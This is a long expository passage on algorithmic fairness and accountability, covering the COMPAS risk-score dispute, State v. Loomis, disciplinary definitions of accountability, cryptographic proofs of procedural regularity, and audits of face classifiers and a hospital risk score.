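Broward's base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. In the formula, that difference alone makes the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had new arrests (72 per cent, against 52 per cent of the white ones), which multiplies the ratio by a further 1.4. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants lowers the ratio by about 15 per cent, giving the 1.9 that ProPublica reported.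 Base rates therefore explain much of the gap, but some of it comes from where the cut-off fell in each group's range of scores.

### What the proofs established

Chouldechova used the formula to prove that if two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same precision in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

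Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not. The short version of their proof needs only one equation. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who will have a new arrest, so the group's average score equals its base rate, p. Call the average score x among people with no new arrest and y among people with one. Then

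(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If y is 0.6 in both groups, base rates of 50 and 30 per cent give x values of 0.40 and about 0.17, as in the example above. Both x and y can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly, with x at 0 and y at 1. All three conditions can be approximately met only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates probabilities by intuition.

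ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of researchers had reached this conclusion independently. The headline goes too far, because equal precision makes some imbalance inevitable, but not necessarily more false positives for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could have matched the white false positive rate at equal precision by missing around 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28 per cent, though few courts would want that.

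A tool can have equal error rates if it gives up calibration, and Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published methods for doing this in 2016. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova equalised the error rates in the Broward data by changing how she interpreted the scores. "You would have to treat people differently," she said. Precision stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants, so a flag no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

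The proofs also don't say which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one.

### Choosing a measure

Whether unequal false positives matter more than unequal precision depends partly on what happens to the people a tool flags. Chouldechova imagined a judge who gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would have no new arrest, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then

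(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, Black defendants in this position would receive an extra 2.6 months on average under Broward's error rates. If a high score instead led to a place on a treatment programme, the same false positives might benefit people, and missing those who needed help would be the more worrying error.

Both measures can also make a bad tool look good. A tool that gave every Black defendant in Broward a 51 per cent risk and every white defendant 39 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, even though it used no information except race. False positive rates depend on whom the police arrest. If officers began arresting large numbers of harmless Black residents, and COMPAS correctly rated them low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall without anyone being better off.

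Choosing between these measures is therefore a value judgement. Srebro objected to equal precision because it leaves one group "paying the price for the uncertainty" in the predictions. Someone mainly worried about victims might care more about false negatives, and Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive. In Broward, the vendor, Northpointe, had made this judgement, and defendants had no say in it. Northpointe said it had designed COMPAS to be equally accurate for all groups. After the findings and the papers that followed, county officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

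### Arrests are not crimes

Every figure in the dispute relies on arrests, because nobody knows who committed another crime. US police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites. Some of ProPublica's "false positives" may therefore have reoffended without being caught, and some of the people counted as correct predictions may have been arrested for something they didn't do.

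Measuring reoffending by arrests would matter less if the police caught offenders from both groups equally often. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group's neighbourhood and 40 per cent in the other's. The measured reoffending rates would be 40 and 20 per cent, and a score calibrated to arrests would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky for the same behaviour. Northpointe could truthfully say that a given score meant the same chance of arrest in both places, but the score would measure police activity as well as crime.

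Nobody has shown that policing explains the whole difference between 51 and 39 per cent in Broward, and the arrest data are not enough to determine how much it explains. This uncertainty weakens both sides' arguments, because ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's defence use the same arrests. The bank in the earlier example had a similar problem, since its own interest rates may have caused some of the defaults it was trying to predict.

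### State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after ProPublica's story, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on whether judges in that state could use COMPAS. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge refused probation, citing the rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

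Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the secret formula, the score described groups of people instead of him, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record that came with the score, and that a score was acceptable as one factor among several. It also held that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, which fits what ProPublica found about women in Broward.

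But the court restricted how judges could use COMPAS. They may not rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. Another required warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis on this point and noted that Northpointe disputed it.

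Warnings may have little effect. Loomis's report already included a warning that scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to consider the score in sentencing, and the judge mentioned it when ruling out probation. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this.

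The warning about minority offenders is especially hard to act on. If a judge mentally lowers Black defendants' scores, there will be fewer false positives, but the scores will predict arrest less accurately. The court did not say which a judge should prefer, so each judge has to resolve the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe alone, and Northpointe did not have to explain its formula to anyone.

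### Testing for unfairness in 2026

In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Graz University of Technology), Ferrara (2026) objects to the common practice of measuring bias with a single number, such as a gap in error rates, and comparing it with a fixed threshold. In a small group the number may be mostly noise, and the problem gets worse as auditors look at combinations of race, sex and age. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and show when there is too little data to reach a conclusion.

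This would not change ProPublica's main finding, because a gap of 21 percentage points between groups of well over a thousand people is far too large to be chance. But it would matter for smaller groups in the same data. ProPublica's model estimated that Native American defendants had about four times the odds of white defendants of getting a medium or high score, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.9 to 18 times. An auditor who looked only at the estimate would report severe bias, even though the data are also consistent with no bias.

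Ferrara also argues that a tool can treat groups unequally even when their results are equal. It might raise one group's scores because of one characteristic and lower them because of another, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara and co-authors calculate how much each input contributed to each person's score, then train a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the tool is treating the groups differently.

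These tests can show more reliably whether a disparity exists and how it arises, but someone still has to decide which disparity to test for. An auditor could be nearly certain that a score is calibrated and that its false positive rates are unequal, as in Broward, and still not know which finding should count. The test of contributions also requires enough access to the model to work out how it produced each score, and Northpointe gave neither ProPublica nor Loomis that access.

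## 2016 to 2024: how law, computing, business, sociology and psychology define the field

Eric Loomis never saw the formula behind his COMPAS score. Scholars disagree about what the court or Northpointe owed him, partly because several disciplines study algorithmic accountability and each defines it in its own way.

| Discipline | A question it would ask about Loomis's score | What accountability means | Usual methods |
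|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Could he challenge it? | Notice, a hearing and reasons | Reading statutes, judgments and official records |
| Computing | Did Northpointe use the same formula for him as for everyone else? | Evidence that other people can check | Proofs, logs and system design |
| Business research | What does a company owe for a product its customers cannot examine? | A firm's duty to answer for its design choices | Ethical argument, surveys and case studies |
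| Sociology | What did court staff do with the score? | A practice among people, some of whom can ask hard questions | Interviews, observation and documents |
| Psychology | Would the judge have used the score differently if told to justify relying on it? | A person's expectation of having to justify what they do | Experiments |

### Law: rules that nobody proposed

When an American agency decides one person's case, constitutional due process entitles that person to notice and a chance to object. When it makes a rule for everyone, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that agencies were using software to do both at once, without either safeguard. Programmers had to translate the law into code, and each mistranslation became a new rule that nobody had proposed or debated.

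Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, CBMS. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Colorado tested the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The programmers took about two years to correct the cancer rule, even though newspapers had reported it. Meanwhile, staff entered fictitious data to get around the errors.

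Those staff reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, so Colorado had human oversight. Citron attributed the failure of this oversight to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for information that might contradict it. She expected the officials who hear appeals to have the same bias. CBMS also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a family that appealed might need an expert to reconstruct them.

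Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide whether to require an extra safeguard like this by weighing its cost against its benefit. Citron objected that courts compare the wrong amounts. A $50,000 fee for an expert to find a faulty rule looks excessive beside one family's $2,000 claim, but if the rule has harmed 1,000 families, the fee comes to $50 per family.

She proposed that agencies publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the no-fly list, and let the public comment on a system's design. She also proposed that they run test cases written by independent policy experts, both before launch and after every rule change. Testing is the strongest of these proposals, because a few cases can reveal a lot. When auditors tried six food-stamp cases on a similar Texas system in 2007, it got four wrong. Publishing code would have helped in Colorado, where programmers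 had written the wrong rules explicitly into the code, but it helps less with machine learning, where the system learns its rules from data.

In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to scores in general. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge the results. The problem later looked worse to Citron. She and Calo (2020) subtitled *The Automated Administrative State* "A Crisis of Legitimacy".

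European lawyers argued instead about what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation, which took effect in 2018, entitles people to this information for certain automated decisions about them. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the individual decision, but the preamble is not legally binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that people could demand only a general description of how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps a person to use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. Under the narrower reading, the bank in the earlier example could tell the refused applicant that her score depends on income, debts and payment history. The broader reading might require the bank to tell her that a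 late payment six years ago had lowered her score by 70 points.

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, found that guidance from an association of technology lawyers reflected the narrower reading. The EU's Court of Justice took a view closer to the broader one in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

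An explanation given to one person cannot reveal discrimination, which shows up only when somebody compares many people. It also does not prove that the company used the rule it describes.

### Computing: proving that an organisation kept to its rule

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a team of computer scientists and lawyers, addressed that last difficulty. They pointed out that someone picked for a tax audit may suspect an official of singling them out even if the tax office has published its selection rule, and that publishing the rule helps tax cheats avoid audits. They therefore looked for a way for an organisation to show, without revealing its rule, that it fixed the rule in advance and applies it consistently, a property they called procedural regularity.

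Their basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The tax office runs a file through a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of digits, the commitment, and a secret opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the commitment, and the office cannot later produce a different file that matches it. The scheme then works as follows:

1. In January, the office commits to its selection software and publishes the commitment, A.
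2. When a taxpayer files a return, the office commits to the return, B.
3. It runs the software on the return and commits to the result, C, which is either "audit" or "no audit".
4. It issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the software in A, applied to the return in B, gives the result in C, and reveals nothing else.
5. The taxpayer, or anyone else, checks the proof and confirms that the office used the same A for everyone.
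6. If the taxpayer sues, a judge can order the office to hand over the software, the return and the keys, and can check them against the commitments.

A toy version of step 4 is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the office gives a return 3 points for unusual deductions and 4 for cash income, a total of 7. It commits to each of these numbers by choosing a secret key and calculating

commitment = the remainder when 2^points × 3^key is divided by 23

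With keys of 5, 2 and 4, the commitments are 12, 6 and 18. The office publishes them along with one more number, 5 + 2 − 4 = 3. Anyone can now check that 12 × 6 and 18 × 3³ both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so if the keys balance, the points must balance too. If the office had falsely committed to a total of 8 with the same key, its third commitment would have been 13, and the remainders would have been 3 and 6.

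The check does not reveal the 3, the 4 or the 7, because any other number of points would produce the same commitment with a suitable key. With a number as small as 23, the office could also find a key that made a false total pass the check. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes finding such a key infeasible. They also use more elaborate proofs that can cover any program.

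Random selection needs extra care because an official could repeat a draw until it picked a particular person. Kroll and colleagues would have the software derive all its random choices from one starting number, the seed. The seed would combine a secret that the office had committed to earlier with values outside its control, such as a public dice roll and the taxpayer's identity number. The office would also have to fix the order of cases, or an official could predict the random values and reorder the cases to get a chosen result. In one rigged draw, an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the system that controlled the drawing and used what it collected to buy winning tickets. He received a ten-year sentence.

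None of this shows that a rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Northpointe could have proved that it scored Loomis with the same formula as everyone else, and ProPublica's complaint would have stood. The method can also prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that bias often originates in society, not in the code, so no constraint set in advance can guarantee fair outcomes. COMPAS supports this objection. Its questionnaire did not ask about race, so reversing a defendant's race would have left the score unchanged, yet the false positive rates still differed.

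Other researchers have applied the same tools to government secrecy. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court-approved surveillance in which judges, investigators and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove that they behaved consistently, without alerting the person under surveillance. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases where even the rules are secret. Such proofs are harder to produce for machine learning because it involves so much computation. A project described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute produced them for logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, but still had to reduce the computation required before it could handle larger models.

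A proof of this kind also doesn't show whether the input was true. If a credit bureau has merged a stranger's missed payments into an applicant's file, the bank can prove only that it correctly applied its rule to a false record. In 2019, Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval proposed decision provenance as a remedy. Each system in a chain records where its data came from, what it did with the data and where it sent the result, so an investigator can trace the refusal back through the bank to the bureau. The trail ends at the first company that keeps no records, so the idea is most useful where a law or contract requires everyone to keep them.

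Even a complete record may not settle who should be held accountable. Poechhacker and Kacianka discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to identify her correctly, the safety driver was distracted, and the car's built-in emergency brake was switched off because it interfered with the autonomous driving. Computer scientists can draw such an accident as a structural causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The driver is among those accountable if an arrow runs from the driver to the car's path, but not if the diagram omits that arrow because the software was in control. The same facts fit both diagrams, so people have to agree on one before they can use it to work out who is accountable.

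### Business research: who answers for an inscrutable product

Suppose a recruiter uses software to score job applicants and rejects a good one. The vendor might say that the recruiter made the decision and that its model is too complex for anyone to explain. Kirsten Martin, an American business ethicist, argued in the Journal of Business Ethics in 2018 that the second claim undermines the first. In her view, a company that develops an algorithm also decides how much of the decision to leave to its users, and if the design prevents them from taking responsibility, the company should answer for the consequences. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) presents her conclusion as a matter of degree, with a company becoming more accountable the more inscrutable it makes its algorithm.

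One vendor might show the recruiter which answers lowered an applicant's score and let her change the result, while another might show her only "43 out of 100". Only the first could fairly say that she had the means to spot the mistake. If Martin is right, trade secrecy makes a company more accountable, and Northpointe's refusal to explain its formula would have strengthened the case for questioning the company.

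This is an ethical argument, so it sets out companies' obligations without giving anyone the power to enforce them. It should not excuse customers either, since a court also makes a choice when it buys a score it cannot examine. Colorado shows the risk of relying too much on design, because staff there could review the computer's decisions and hundreds of thousands of errors still got through. A vendor could build in an override, see that customers ignore it, and still claim to have met its obligations.

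### Sociology: what people do with an algorithm

Researchers can observe whether anyone uses an override. In a 2017 paper, Rob Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland, set out six ways to study algorithms. Researchers can read the code, write their own version and note the choices they have to make, or reverse-engineer the system from outside. They can also interview or observe the programmers, study the laws, budgets and institutions around the system, and examine how it affects people's lives. Kitchin recommended combining these methods because each leaves gaps.

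The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork at a company that made recommendation software for music streaming services. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) reports his finding that people there used "algorithm" loosely, for various properties of the whole system. A company asked to disclose "the algorithm" could therefore hand over a file that its own engineers would not regard as the thing making the recommendations. *Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) applies Seaver's approach to a public recommender system.

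Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford listed ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing*, which appeared online in 2016. Some concern power, because disclosure changes little if nobody who sees the information can act on it, and it can leave individuals to police companies by themselves. In practice, disclosure can also expose vulnerable people, and an organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. People may see a system without understanding it, and it may have changed by the time they look. Ananny and Crawford wanted investigators to examine the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of looking inside one component.

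Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, asked who would examine algorithms that were made transparent. They drew on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models used in government and the analytics industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people read the documentation. They also felt that opening the model had made people less inclined to dispute its results, and the label "open-source" seemed to reassure people who had not checked the model themselves.

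Experts may also fail to question a model critically. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well qualified because it used the same kind of simulation. Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made it unlikely to question whether that kind of simulation was suitable. Even the people who ran Pensim2 understood only parts of it. One developer said of its statistical equations, "I have no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place."

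They concluded that an algorithm cannot be accountable without a critical audience, which needs expertise, time, independence and a reason to care. The evidence about the 2050 Calculator is weak because it consists of the developers' impressions, with no closed version for comparison. The general claim is more convincing because it fits other cases. Broward County's records, for example, were public, but reporters had to analyse them to find the error rates.

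### Psychology: expecting to justify a decision

In psychology, accountability can exist without any forum. Poechhacker and Kacianka note that psychologists study "felt accountability", meaning whether the individual feels accountable. A clerk who wrongly believes that a supervisor reads her logs feels accountable, while an executive who ignores a parliamentary summons may not. Researchers can therefore study accountability in a laboratory by telling some people that they will have to explain themselves and comparing them with people who were told nothing.

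In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task to test whether accountability reduces errors from trusting an automated aid. The aid helped participants but sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. People who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. This supports Citron's proposal that officials who hear appeals should have to explain in detail how far they relied on a computer. She cites research in which operators who had to give such explanations showed less automation bias.

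A 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they make up their minds and do not know what their audience wants to hear. An official who learns only after a decision that she must defend it may just look for arguments in its favour. A form that asks for reasons at the end of a hearing could have this effect.

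Extra care can also make performance worse. Nguyen and colleagues report a 2021 experiment by León, Chiou and Wilkins in which people under pressure to account for themselves shared more resources with an AI partner and took longer to decide, but performed worse with a better-performing partner. Perhaps they second-guessed a partner that was usually right. If so, making officials accountable would help most where the software is poor and could do harm where it is good, and officials often do not know how good their software is.

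In other experiments, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people whom they blamed for crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. Readers of the Uber case might therefore blame the safety driver more than the company whose software also failed.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that people felt less moral outrage at an algorithm that discriminated in hiring than at a person who did, because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. This complicates Diakopoulos's approach, which relied on public pressure to make companies respond. But both sets of experiments used short descriptions of invented events, and people may react differently when a company has rejected their own application.

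### Attempts at a common definition

Donia (2022) argued that people's assumptions about algorithms and their ideas of accountability affect each other. Someone who thinks of an algorithm as code will want proofs about the code, while someone who thinks of it as a group of people working together will want to interview them. Many researchers do not say which view of algorithms they hold. A 2023 review by Kempton, Parmiggiani and Vassilakopoulou, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that almost half the papers it examined used the word "accountability" without defining it.

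Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, tried to define algorithmic accountability. Wieringa collected 242 articles in English from 2008 to 2018 and identified 93 as the core of the field. Few authors used the term "algorithmic accountability" in the early years, so Wieringa also searched for related topics such as AI ethics and the regulation of algorithms. The resulting definition expands Bovens's relationship between actor and forum.

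- It calls for "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system". No single person can explain the refusal, because the vendor knows the formula, the bureau knows the file and the managers know why they set the cut-off at 600.
- The account follows the system through its whole life. The vendor's choice of training data ten years ago belongs in it, and so does last week's decision by the loan officer.
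- Several kinds of actor, such as decision makers, developers and users, must explain and justify their design, decisions or use, and also the effects.
- The forum may be inside or outside the organisation, and formal or informal. The bank's own ethics committee, an ombudsman and a newspaper all qualify.
- An account may be "modular", covering one part such as the credit file, or "integral", covering the entire system.
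- Questioning, judgement and consequences work as they do for Bovens, but the consequences may fall on more than one actor.
- Each such relationship starts from a particular view of what accountability is for. One forum may want to prevent abuse of power, while another wants the bank to learn from its mistakes.

The distinction between modular and integral accounts is the most useful addition. The vendor, the bureau and the bank could each give a satisfactory account of its own part while nobody explained how the parts combined to refuse a creditworthy applicant. The definition helps less in deciding who should give the integral account. It also covers so many actors, forums and purposes that almost any inquiry fits.

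Wieringa later applied accountability theory to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023) concludes that political scrutiny before a system goes into use is vital but precarious.

Nguyen and colleagues covered later work, searching five databases in July 2023 for articles about AI and accountability. Of the 880 articles they screened, they analysed the 67 that remained after removing duplicates and articles that only mentioned the subject. They sorted their findings under six themes from Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein's 1987 book on public services, and divided the themes into 13 dimensions.

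| Theme | Dimensions | Articles discussing it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what sets the process off | Errors and biases; consequences of using AI; violations of law or contract | 36 |
| Entity: who has to answer | Individuals; organisations; algorithmic actors | 51 |
| Situation: when it happened | The AI lifecycle | 19 |
| Forum: who asks | Individuals; organisations | 27 |
| Criteria: how the forum judges | Laws; standards | 41 |
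| Sanctions: what follows | Punitive measures; redress | 24 |

The last column shows that three-quarters of the articles discuss who should answer, but only 40 per cent discuss to whom, and barely a third discuss what happens if the answer is bad. Nguyen and colleagues say the articles treat sanctions vaguely. Their third kind of entity, the algorithmic actor, is also doubtful, since they accept that an algorithm without legal personality cannot be held accountable under present law.

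The 2024 review by Nguyen and colleagues covers computing, law and policy, and information systems well, and includes some work from ethics and social science. Wieringa's review draws on data studies, law, computing and governance. Psychology barely appears in either, and enters the 2024 review mostly through information systems researchers who borrowed its methods. Because Nguyen and colleagues searched only for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", their references include nothing by Citron, Diakopoulos, Kitchin or Kroll. In a separate review of anthropological work, published in the Annual Review of Anthropology in 2023, Schinkel recommends studying "algorithmic ecologies", which include infrastructures, interfaces and investors' interests as well as code.

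Deborah Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), doubted that there was yet an established practice to define. She thought Bovens had described relationships in which both sides already accept that the actor owes an explanation. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud was exposed, everyone, including Volkswagen, agreed that the company owed one. But a factory may refuse to tell its neighbours what it puts in their water because no law requires it to. Johnson regards accountability as a social practice for constraining power, so she would not simply conclude that the factory is unaccountable. The neighbours' demand may be how a new practice begins.

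In her view, people help to create an obligation by acting as if it exists. Even a company that answers complaints about pollution with a report on its charitable work has conceded that it owes the public some kind of report. This reading is generous, because the company may equally have learned that a glossy report stops the questions, much as the developers of the 2050 Calculator found that openness discouraged scrutiny.

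Johnson left four questions for anyone trying to establish the practice: who the actors and forums should be, what norms they should share, where and how actors should give their accounts, and what sanctions should follow. She answered only part of the first question, holding that the actors must be the people and organisations that design and use algorithms. This was in line with her objection to Floridi and Sanders, who thought software itself could be accountable.

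She considered the lack of shared norms the most striking gap. If a bridge collapses, investigators can ask whether the manufacturer made the beam to standard, whether the engineers calculated its dimensions correctly and whether the authorities allowed too much weight on the bridge. For each question, there is an accepted norm and somebody who was supposed to follow it. Designers of algorithms had no comparable public norms for choosing data, weighting its features or deciding when a model is accurate enough to use. In Broward County, for example, Northpointe and ProPublica could agree on how often COMPAS was wrong, but they had no accepted standard for deciding what error rate was too high, or for whom.

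## From 2018: audits that named companies, and audits inside them

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that labelled photographed faces as male or female. Their documentation gave no results on the standard tests for this task. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the software themselves and published the error rates under the companies' names.

### Three face classifiers

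A test set can hide errors if it includes few of the people a product fails on. Buolamwini and Gebru examined one that the US government had released in 2015. About 80 per cent of the people in it had lighter skin, and only 4 per cent were women with darker skin. They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and together their members had a wide range of skin tones.

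The researchers recorded skin type instead of race, because skin tone varies widely among people Americans call Black, and racial categories differ between countries. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. The researchers then compared the three lighter types with the three darker ones. The products offered only two labels, man and woman, so the researchers used the same two and assigned them based on each politician's name, title and photograph.

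| Share of faces mislabelled, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21 per cent of the set but accounted for at least 61 per cent of each product's errors. A company could still have truthfully advertised an accuracy of around 90 per cent. Results by skin type alone would also have been misleading, because Face++ mislabelled 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people and almost all of those it mislabelled were women.

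The photographs might have caused some of the errors, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and sharp. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 24 per cent of darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could have been as high as 11 per cent, which is still less than half the rate measured for darker-skinned women. Differences between countries' photographs therefore don't explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies' training data had too few darker-skinned women, but the companies had not disclosed that data.

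### The follow-up test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered.

| Darker-skinned women mislabelled | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
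| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies clearly improved on this test, but it is much less clear that the audit caused the improvement, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent that year, it would have improved by about as much as IBM's without anyone naming the company. The comparison also covered only five companies, which the researchers did not choose at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the publicity may have affected Kairos too.

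Better evidence comes from the companies themselves. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so the audit probably influenced at least those two. It is harder to tell whether naming them in public made a difference. The auditors had sent all three companies the results privately on 19 December 2017. IBM released its new version 66 days later, two weeks after the New York Times reported the study, and had probably started work before that report. But IBM also knew that the study would be published. A stronger test would audit a larger group of companies, publicly name a random half of them, and then audit them all again.

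IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. A customer whose application used every answer would have had the higher error rate.

Fixing errors in the audited task did not fix them in related tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False positives were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The repairs could also do harm. To get more varied faces, IBM built a data set from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help develop facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market and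 Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of its product. Both decisions followed mass protests over racial equality in the United States, so they are weak evidence of what the audits achieved.

### A health score that predicted cost

Buolamwini and Gebru needed only photographs and a customer's access to the software, which would not have been enough to audit a product that hospitals use on their patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported on software that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

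The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

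This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict a patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Suppose two women both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees her doctors ten times a year, which costs $9,000. The other struggles to get time off work or reach a clinic, so she goes four times, which costs $5,000. Software that accurately predicts cost will give the first woman a higher score. She may then get a nurse, while the second woman, who is just as ill and already receives less care, does not.

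The hospital's averages fit this explanation. White patients averaged 1.2 active chronic conditions and cost $7,540 a year, while Black patients averaged 1.9 and cost $8,442. That is roughly $6,300 per condition for white patients and $4,400 for Black patients. This comparison is crude because some conditions cost far more to treat than others, but it shows how Black patients could have higher average costs even if less was spent on them for the same amount of illness.

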